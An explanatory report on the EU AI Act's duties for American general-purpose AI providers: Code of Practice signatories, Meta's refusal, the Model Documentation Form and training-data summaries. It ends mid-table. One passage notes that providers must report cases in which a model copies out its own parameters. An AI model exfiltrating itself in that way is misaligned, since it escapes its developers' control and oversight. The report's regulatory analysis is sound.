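# What American AI companies tell the EU AI Office about their frontier models

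## The AI Office, the AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, under the European Union's AI Act. American companies build many of the most capable of these models and sell access to them in Europe, so they must give the AI Office information about how they made a model and what harm it could do, and report to it when something goes seriously wrong. Most of what they submit is confidential, so it is hard to tell how much the Office learns beyond what the companies publish.

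The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database. The decision places the office inside the Commission's department for digital policy and under that department's annual management plan, so it is not an independent agency. In the AI Act, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company that files a document with the AI Office therefore files it with the institution that proposes EU laws and conducts trade talks with Washington. The office can seek technical advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the European Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules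 and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Act applies to American companies because it covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years, and must resign and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules.

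### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The legal definition requires "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission has supplied a rule of thumb. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That much computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the definition if it is too narrow, and a versatile model can meet the definition with less computation.

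The tier of systemic-risk models begins a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that models above this threshold have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also place a model in the tier by its own decision, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. A provider may contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Evidence of good safeguards will generally not be enough, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still presents a systemic risk, even if the risk is acceptable. The extra duties apply while the challenge is pending. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

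All of this depends on the provider's own estimate of its model's training compute. The provider can base the estimate on the model's architecture or on the hardware it used, and it must include compute used to generate synthetic training data unless those data are publicly accessible. Under the Act, the provider need not publish the total, but the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

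### What the Act requires

Two articles contain most of the duties. Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models (official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page). Article 55 adds duties only for systemic-risk models (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*).

| Duty | Article | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, and inform companies that build on the model | 53 | Every provider, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
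| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 | Every provider |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | 53 | Every provider |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | 55 | Systemic-risk models only |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55 | Systemic-risk models only |
| Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office | 55 | Systemic-risk models only |
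| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | 55 | Systemic-risk models only |

Of the four duties in Article 55, only the one on incidents requires a provider to report anything to the AI Office. A provider must also evaluate its model and document the adversarial testing, but the article does not require it to submit the results. Under Article 53, the provider draws up technical documentation "for the purpose of providing it, upon request", so it does not have to send the documentation until someone asks.

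Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's training compute before they start a large training run, so a notification can arrive well before the public has heard of the model. The notification may not contain much, because the Act requires only the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

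### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies what a company should do under broad terms such as "assess and mitigate". Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three separately authored chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, a standard form for a model's technical facts. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Both are open to any provider of a general-purpose model, whereas the much longer Safety and Security chapter concerns the few companies with systemic-risk models.

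The Safety and Security chapter turns the general duties of Article 55 into specific documents for the AI Office. A signatory commits to writing a Safety and Security Framework, its standing policy for assessing and limiting systemic risks, and to giving the AI Office an unredacted copy. It also commits to a Model Report for each systemic-risk model. Article 55 does not mention either document by name.

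Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can sign a single chapter, as Elon Musk's xAI did with Safety and Security. Signatories can prove more simply that they comply with the Act, by pointing to their adherence to the Code, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies. A provider that doesn't sign, such as Meta, still has the same duties under the Act. It has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it fulfils them, and the Commission judges whether those means are good enough.

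Signing the Code brings limited legal benefit. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate, but this does not make signatories immune from enforcement. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they grant no presumption of conformity, which would put the burden on the Commission to show that a company had broken the rules. Under the Act, only harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards, bring that presumption, and only for the obligations they cover. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's reserve power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission therefore cannot use that route to make the Code as it stands binding, and a company that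 declines to sign does not owe the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's format.

### From voluntary dialogue to enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Code came out. For the first year the AI Office had no power to enforce them. During that year the Commission asked providers of systemic-risk models for "proactive reporting" and promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith. But it called notifications straightforward and wanted them without further delay.

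Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office calls "technical compliance dialogues", its working-level talks with companies, a first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

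Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2027 deadline can also cover new releases, because the Commission counts every version that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training, on a broad mass of data) as one model. If a company takes a model that it was already selling in Europe in early 2025, trains it further and releases the result in 2026 under a new name, the 2027 deadline may still apply. The Commission concedes that working out whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public, so outsiders cannot always tell whether the duties have begun.

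### How information reaches the AI Office

The documents reach Brussels by four routes.

Companies send the AI Office some documents without being asked. The only one that the Act itself requires from every company concerned is the notification of a systemic-risk model. Signatories of the Code of Practice also send their Frameworks and Model Reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must finalise its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and must then give the AI Office access within five business days. It must give the office access to later versions on the same terms. It sends the Model Report around the time of release.

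Providers keep other documents, including the technical documentation, until the AI Office requests them, so a company can comply fully without the AI Office knowing what they contain. Signatories record the technical documentation on the Model Documentation Form, which they must complete before release, keep current and store for at least ten years. National authorities can also obtain the contents by asking the AI Office to request them on their behalf.

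A provider has to file an incident report only if a serious incident occurs. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, but the Commission also applies it to general-purpose models. The Commission believes providers must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) and cases in which the model copies them out by itself. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines, the shortest of which is two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. However, the provider first decides whether an event meets the definition, and it may never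 report an event it classifies as less serious.

Finally, some information is public. This includes the training-data summary and the summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports that the Code has signatories publish where this is necessary to reduce risk. It also includes system cards, in which developers describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anyone can read this material, so any advantage the AI Office has over a careful reader must come from the documents that companies send to it or keep for it, and from their incident reports.

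In the compliance dialogues, officials can also ask questions that aren't on any form. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report its provider. The office promises to keep these tips confidential, so they are even harder for outsiders to see than the companies' filings.

### Confidentiality and what outsiders can know

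Articles 53 and 55 both end with a reference to Article 78, the Act's rule on confidentiality. *Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, along with security interests and the integrity of investigations. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for their task, and must delete them once they no longer need them. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy.

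According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, authorities need confidentiality for "trustful and constructive cooperation". This reasoning has some merit, particularly for a regulator that prefers to work through conversation, because a company that expected its risk assessments to appear in the press would presumably write them with the press in mind. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 appears to balance secrecy against scrutiny but fails to do so in practice, and it proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The post quotes Article 78 as saying that confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement, but the article contains no such sentence. It lists effective implementation of the Act among the interests that confidentiality is meant to protect. If anything, this strengthens the post's argument, because the text is less balanced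 than the post assumes.

In practice, people outside the Commission and the companies cannot see the documents. They have to rely on the legal texts, official statements, what the companies choose to disclose, and press reports. These sources support claims of different strength, which are easy to confuse.

A document is *owed* if the Act requires it or if the company has committed to it by signing the Code. A reader can establish this from the texts, at least where the duties clearly already apply to the model. A delivery is *confirmed* if the Commission or the company has said that it took place, or if credible reporting has established it. Even then, the evidence rests on someone's statement, and it usually shows that a document was delivered but little of what it contained. Otherwise, delivery is *unknown*, which does not mean that the company failed to deliver.

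In its account of the first year, the Commission said that the AI Office had received information from providers of the most advanced models and held compliance dialogues with them. It also said that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it. The account does not name any company, model or document, so it cannot confirm that any particular Model Report arrived.

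## Which American companies signed, and why Meta refused

Nine American companies have signed the Code, and eight of them appear to have accepted all of it. In September 2026, the European Commission's public list of signatories had 21 names and a note that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The table shows the American signatories, with Meta added for comparison.

| Company | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and Security |
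|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ServiceNow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WRITER | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |

The Commission doesn't list signatories by chapter, so for the eight full signatories the last column rests on the assumption that it would have noted any exception, as it did for xAI. That assumption is safer for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than for ServiceNow or WRITER, which sell AI tools to businesses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that has no systemic-risk model and doesn't plan one may sign the Safety and Security chapter but doesn't need to.

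In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies besides xAI as signatories. By September eight little-known firms were no longer listed and one had joined, with no explanation on the page. Signatories may withdraw at any time. The nine American companies were the same on both dates, but this report does not cover signatures or withdrawals since September.

Apple and Nvidia are also missing from the list, although both develop general-purpose models. Their absence is harder to interpret than Meta's because the Commission set no deadline for signing, and a company that hasn't signed doesn't have to give a reason.

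### What the companies said when they signed

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign if the AI Board approved the Code in its current form. It later described itself as the first American company to have done so. Most of OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is about investment, such as data centres, AI in Estonian schools and funds for start-ups. The company complained that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe, and said compliance should be as simple as possible for smaller European firms. It presented the Code as a continuation of its existing safety work, pointing to its Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks from its models), its system cards and a website with safety test results. All of these are public, and OpenAI did not mention what else the AI Office would receive.

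Anthropic put more weight on disclosure. It argued that developers should be accountable for documenting how they identify, assess and mitigate risks. It expected the Code's Safety and Security Frameworks to build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. It also asked for flexibility, because it had revised that policy several times and the industry was still working out how to assess some of the risks the Code names. The policy is public, so if Anthropic's Framework follows it closely, the AI Office learns mainly what the company leaves out of the public version.

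Google signed with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final text came closer to supporting innovation than the first draft had, but it remained worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and "requirements that expose trade secrets". The worry about trade secrets affects what the AI Office learns, because the most informative filings would contain the details that a company most wants to protect. But Google did not say which requirements it meant, and the Act's confidentiality rule already covers what companies send to the AI Office. Google may have been objecting to the information that providers must publish or pass to other companies, or it may doubt how well the Commission keeps secrets.

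xAI was harsher, although it also signed. Its statement of 31 July 2025, which appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), accepted that part of the Act and the Code promotes AI safety. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

Copyright is the one specific complaint that Google and xAI share. None of the four companies singled out the Framework or the Model Report for criticism, even though these are the main documents that signatories promise to send to the AI Office.

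### Meta's refusal

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, Meta announced that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported him as saying that this over-reach would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and stunt the European companies that want to build on them.

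Kaplan presented the objection that the Code exceeds the law as a concern Meta shared with European businesses. Chief executives of European companies had criticised the process, but Euronews describes them as asking for more time to comply, which is a different complaint. Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, so anyone testing his claim has to work out which ones he could have meant.

MLex (2025) noted that Meta refused even after the Commission had clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters of the Code. On the day of Kaplan's statement, the Commission also published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover, which resolved some of the open legal questions. It told companies that declined to sign that the Act would still bind them.

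### How far the Code supports Meta's complaints

Kaplan had a point that a company that signs the Code takes on tasks the Act never mentions, such as writing a Model Report and meeting fixed deadlines for incident reports. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes a description of the Code as guidance that helps providers meet their obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This is correct in the sense that nobody has to sign.

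"Far beyond the scope" is still an exaggeration on safety. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate the risks, and it is hard to see how the Commission could check this if companies did not write down their assessments and show them to someone. The Framework and the Model Report are one way to do that. They serve duties that the Act already contains, though a company could argue that they are too long or too detailed.

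The complaint is stronger for copyright. The Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law, including the right of rights holders to opt out of having their work copied for AI training. The Code adds practical steps, such as helping rights holders find out about the web crawlers that collect training data and whether these obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what crawlers may visit. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, signatories should also publish what else they do to respect such opt-outs. It is debatable whether this exceeds the Act or only spells out a duty to respect opt-outs. But copyright cannot fully explain Meta's refusal, because Meta could have left out the Copyright chapter and signed the one on safety, as xAI did two weeks later.

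Kaplan's claim about legal uncertainty also has some basis. The Code brings no presumption of conformity, so a signatory could follow it and still be found to have broken the Act. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years and may propose changes. But the Commission invites signatories to sign any updated version separately and lets them withdraw. A company that doesn't sign has no agreed template, so it chooses its own means of compliance and waits for the Commission to judge them.

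Signing would look like the better choice if certainty were the only consideration. In *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI linked its signature to a belief in clear, workable rules that give companies certainty. But a cautious lawyer might still advise against signing, because the Commission concentrates its enforcement on whether signatories keep the Code's detailed promises. A company outside the Code can argue about what the Act's general wording requires. Meta has not given this as its reason for refusing, but it is more plausible than uncertainty alone.

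The text of the Code is not enough to determine whether Kaplan's prediction that it would throttle frontier AI in Europe was correct. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic evidently kept releasing new models after signing, but they might have released more in Europe, or released them sooner, if they had not signed.

### Meta's position since

Meta was still missing from the Commission's list in September 2026, but it has signed a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. This code covers how AI-generated text, images and other material are marked and labelled. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta as a signatory of the code's section for providers, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code had 266 signatories in mid-November 2026, and xAI was not one of them.

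Meta signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated material, so it does not reject such codes on principle. The labelling code covers watermarks and similar measures, which are useful to people who come across this material, but it does not cover risk reports on individual models. The AI Office therefore learns little from Meta's signature about what the company's most capable models can do.

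### What Meta and xAI still owe

Signing changes which documents a company sends without being asked, and what form they take. The table compares the three positions for a systemic-risk model placed on the EU market.

| Information for the AI Office | Full signatory, such as OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of the model | Required by the Act | Required by the Act | Required by the Act |
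| Technical documentation, on request | Required by the Act, on the Code's form | Required by the Act, in a format of its choice | Required by the Act, in a format of its choice |
| Safety and Security Framework | Promised under the Code | Promised under the Code | Not owed in this form |
| Model Report | Promised under the Code | Promised under the Code | Not owed in this form |
| Serious incident report | Required by the Act, with the Code's deadlines | Required by the Act, with the Code's deadlines | Required by the Act, "without undue delay" |
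| Explanation of other means of compliance | Not needed | Expected for transparency and copyright | Expected for all three chapters |

Meta's refusal matters most around the time of a release. OpenAI has promised to send a Model Report without waiting for a request. Meta must notify the Commission that a model exists, but the Act sets no date by which it must give a full account of the model's risks. The Commission's FAQ partly fills this gap. Companies outside the Code "will have to report the measures they have implemented", and the Commission expects them to explain how those measures satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis, in which a company such as Meta would compare its own measures with those in the Code.

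A frank gap analysis could be revealing because Meta would have to identify where it departs from the Code and defend each departure, whereas a signatory's Model Report describes what the company has done. But the gap analysis is only an example in the FAQ, and Meta could explain itself another way.

The Commission also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life. It says the AI Office understands less about how these companies comply and needs more detail from them, including about changes to a model after its release. By refusing, Meta could therefore end up disclosing more than a signatory does, depending on whether officials ask and whether they know enough about the model to ask the right questions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*,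 reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

### Meta's 2026 models

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without publishing its weights (parameters). Meta has since released several updates. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described version 1.3 as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Act's top tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, so if Wang is right, Meta would find it difficult to argue that version 1.3 does not belong there.

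Meta would owe the same documentation for a frontier model whether or not it published the weights. The Act exempts open-source models only if their licence does not ban commercial use or limit the number of users, and the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models in any case. Meta still planned to publish the weights for version 1.2 and had not decided about 1.3.

The date a model reached the EU market matters more, because the transition period covers models that were there before August 2025. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out the deadline for each model separately. Muse Spark came out well after the cut-off, so the duties should already apply wherever Meta offers it in the EU, unless it shares a pre-training run with an older model that was on the EU market.

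There is no public confirmation that Meta has notified the European Commission of any Muse Spark model, supplied technical documentation for one or submitted a gap analysis. It may have done all three. The Commission has all providers submit their filings through EU SEND, a secure platform, and outsiders could not see a filing there from Meta or from OpenAI.

A regulator would naturally ask about Meta's public claims. When version 1.3 came out, Wang said the model had undergone extensive safety testing, was more aware of its own limits, and tended to seek confirmation before irreversible actions. Google or Anthropic would have to support such claims in a Model Report, but the AI Office sees Meta's evidence only if Meta volunteers it or officials ask for it. Officials had cause to ask by August 2026, when the office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies. Borak (2026) reported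 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI is in nearly the same position as OpenAI on sharing information about risk. It has made the same promises on Frameworks, Model Reports and incident deadlines, and it cannot rely on the Act's vaguer wording instead without withdrawing its signature or breaking those promises.

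xAI owes its technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary only under the Act, and it has not committed to the Model Documentation Form. The AI Office may get the same facts in another arrangement, which would make them harder to compare with those of other companies, or it may get only the minimum that the Act lists.

Whether xAI has sent the AI Office any of these documents is unknown.

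### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that sign the Code can also join the Signatory Taskforce, a forum that the AI Office chairs. It first met on 30 January 2026. Werner (2026) reported in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that most signatories have joined, and Bertuzzi (2026) named OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*. Meta has no seat because membership is open only to signatories.

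The Taskforce's job is to help companies apply the Code consistently. Members exchange views on what the Code's commitments mean in practice, comment on draft guidance, and discuss new research and technical developments. They may also hear from outside experts. The AI Office must call a meeting at least once a year but has done so much more often. The fourth meeting took place on 17 July 2026, two weeks before the Office's enforcement powers began.

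According to CADE's account of that fourth meeting, the AI Office explained how a company can study the use of a model after release to find risks that earlier tests missed. It also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies put in their safety frameworks. Under such a clause, a company may go ahead with more capable models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office told members to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Companies could presumably invoke them in response to a release by a non-signatory such as Meta.

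In these discussions, information flowed mainly from the AI Office to the companies. CADE's account does not mention any company presenting test results or describing a particular model, and it would be odd to do so in front of competitors. The discussions probably help officials understand where companies find the Code difficult and may improve the Frameworks and Model Reports that companies send separately. The AI Office publishes a list of members and high-level summaries of the meetings, but it may leave out commercially confidential matters, so outsiders cannot rule out that a company has occasionally said more.

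## The Model Documentation Form

Companies that sign the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to documenting each general-purpose model by the time they place it on the EU market. They may use the chapter's Model Documentation Form or record the same information in another format.

Providers fill in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* by ticking boxes, entering numbers and writing short descriptions, with recommended lengths of no more than 400 words. Crosses beside each item show who may receive the answer. The table covers the form's main items.

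| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, model name, release dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type of architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses and acceptable-use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |
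| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of training data and their broad origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| How the provider cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for illegal content and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
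| Length of training | Days and chip-days | Range | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |

### What providers fill in

The first items identify the model. If it is a modified version of a model already on the market, the provider names the original. Most of this information is public. The authorities can also get evidence that a model is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint of its files.

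The recommended length for the architecture description is 20 words, and the example given is "a transformer architecture", which describes nearly every large language model. Providers have another 100 words for the main design decisions. They also list the model's inputs and outputs, its distribution channels, its licence, and the uses they intend or forbid. A customer could find much of this in a company's product pages and terms of service.

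Providers have 400 words to describe the main stages of training and 200 to explain their choices. The sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then trains on human preferences. A company that wrote at this level of detail would tell officials little they could not find in a textbook.

The provider ticks the sources of its training data: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data (data that AI models generated) or anything else. It then describes how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and any methods it used to detect bias, illegal material and unlawfully processed personal data. If it bought data from others, it explains how it obtained the rights to that data, unless the public summary already covers this.

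The last items concern computation and energy. The provider gives the energy used for training in megawatt-hours and explains how it measured or estimated the figure. If a cloud or hardware company has not supplied the necessary data, the provider may enter "N/A" but must describe what is missing. It also reports the computation needed to run the model on a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

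### The figures companies keep secret

American developers do not usually publish the parameter counts, training compute, exact amounts of data or energy use of their leading closed models. The AI Office would get these to two significant figures. It would also get the length of training in chip-days, a measure of how many chips a company used and for how long. National authorities would get some of the same facts in coarser form. For parameters, the highest range is "more than 1 trillion".

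With the exact figures, officials could check a company's answers against each other. Training compute is commonly estimated at about six operations per parameter for each training token. The form's sample entries include 7.3 × 10^10 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. A model with both would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, or two thirds of the threshold for the systemic-risk tier. If a provider reported a very different total, officials would have reason to ask why. They could also check the total against the chip-days. The estimate works less well for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, because the form requires only the total parameter count.

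The form is weaker on data sources. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) said the new law would force open one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets, its training data. But the form has no field for website names, and a provider can describe its sources without naming any. The public summary, which every provider must publish, is supposed to include such names. The AI Office could therefore learn less about data sources from a completed form than anyone could from a proper public summary.

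The form also has no field for dangerous capabilities or the results of safety tests. Providers of systemic-risk models document those under the Safety and Security chapter.

### Available only on request

Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, who led the working group on transparency, write in their introduction to the chapter that information for the authorities is "only to be made available following a request from the AI Office". A signatory therefore fills in the form and keeps it, but doesn't have to submit it unless the Office asks.

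Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of a request. They may ask only for items strictly necessary for the AI Office's tasks at the time, which makes it hard to routinely collect every company's complete form. A request on behalf of a national authority might, for instance, concern a high-risk AI system that one company built on another's model. Signatories also commit to providing information beyond what the form covers if the office needs it.

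The AI Office sets the deadline for an answer in each request, under Article 91 of the Act; the Code sets no standard one. The company must then supply the latest version of the form. It must also keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, so an official investigating a 2026 model in 2034 could still ask for what the company wrote at its release. The form may be most useful after an accident, when a company would find it harder to give a convenient account of how it had trained the model if it had already written one down.

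There is no public confirmation that the AI Office has requested a completed form from an American company, or that any company has sent one. For the first year, the AI Office could only have asked informally, and the European Commission has not named the documents it received that year.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, concludes from them that the office expects companies to have drafted the necessary documentation by now. This does not mean that the office has demanded to see the documentation, and it is unknown whether it has seen any.

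### What customers can get

Unlike the AI Office, companies that build on a signatory's model should receive their part of the documentation without having to request it. That part includes the range for the number of parameters, which the public may not know. If a company needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory must normally answer within 14 days, although it may protect its trade secrets.

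Signatories must also publish contact details that customers and the AI Office can use to request documentation. OpenAI appears to do this through a web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, where people can request model documentation or complain that the company has broken its commitments under the Copyright chapter. OpenAI directs reports of security incidents elsewhere.

OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* presents documentation requests as support for its EU customers. OpenAI promises to acknowledge and review submissions, but the page doesn't list the available documents or repeat the Code's 14-day deadline. A journalist or researcher could presumably fill in the web form too, but the Code gives them no right to an answer. It only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation.

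### The public summary of training data

The training-data summary is the public counterpart to the form. The requirement to publish one applies to Meta and xAI as well as OpenAI, and to developers of open-source models. Providers must use the Commission's template and publish the summary on their website by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company that fails to publish one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

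The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Providers give the amount of data in very broad ranges, which protects their trade secrets, but they must be more specific about its sources. They must list all large public datasets, the names of their web crawlers, and the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. These details are meant to help copyright holders and others find out whether a company may have used their material.

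OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the highest range for every kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. On the Model Documentation Form, OpenAI would have to give specific figures, such as 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. The public summary template has no field for training compute or the number of parameters.

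OpenAI did disclose in the summary that it collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, and generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a source. The template requires the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI listed only categories such as legal and government resources, document-hosting services and "region-specific portals".

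Anthropic answered the same question in much the same way. Its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) mentions technical documentation, reference sites and mathematics sites, and adds that they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. The summary is more informative elsewhere, disclosing that part of the data came from "acquired physical texts" and that Anthropic trained on the chats of users who allowed it.

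### A slow start

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish summaries began. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter* the following month, Uuk reported concerns about whether the company was complying with the Act. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found a single sentence on training data in GPT-5's system card. OpenAI wrote that the data came from the public internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers. Google published a somewhat longer passage with Gemini 3 in November. Open Future argued that neither passage came close to the detail in the template.

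Despite the criticism, GPT-5 may not have needed a summary at that point. If it shared a pre-training run with a model that OpenAI was already selling in the EU, OpenAI would have until August 2027 to provide one. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, the Commission was still assessing whether newer models fell under the immediate obligations.

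By March 2026 the delay was harder to defend. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Of the five it assessed from other developers, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. Small open-source teams had produced good summaries, so a company the size of Google can hardly use the work involved as an excuse. The researchers suspected that the large developers were taking advantage of the AI Office's lack of enforcement powers.

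The dates on OpenAI's summaries support that suspicion. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that GPT-5.5 was not a modification of an earlier model and went on the EU market on 23 April 2026. The summary was therefore due that day, but the first version is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated a day later. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the gap between release and summary was two weeks, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026).

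Anthropic started using the template at about the same time. In mid-July the blogger Maynard found that the company had not yet used it for any model, including its flagship, Fable 5. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July, the day the model reached the EU market.

### More summaries, few details

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, tracks the summaries and grades them for transparency and usefulness. At the start of December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries from around the world and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The table counts those from American companies that have signed at least part of the Code, and from Meta.

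| Company | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 |
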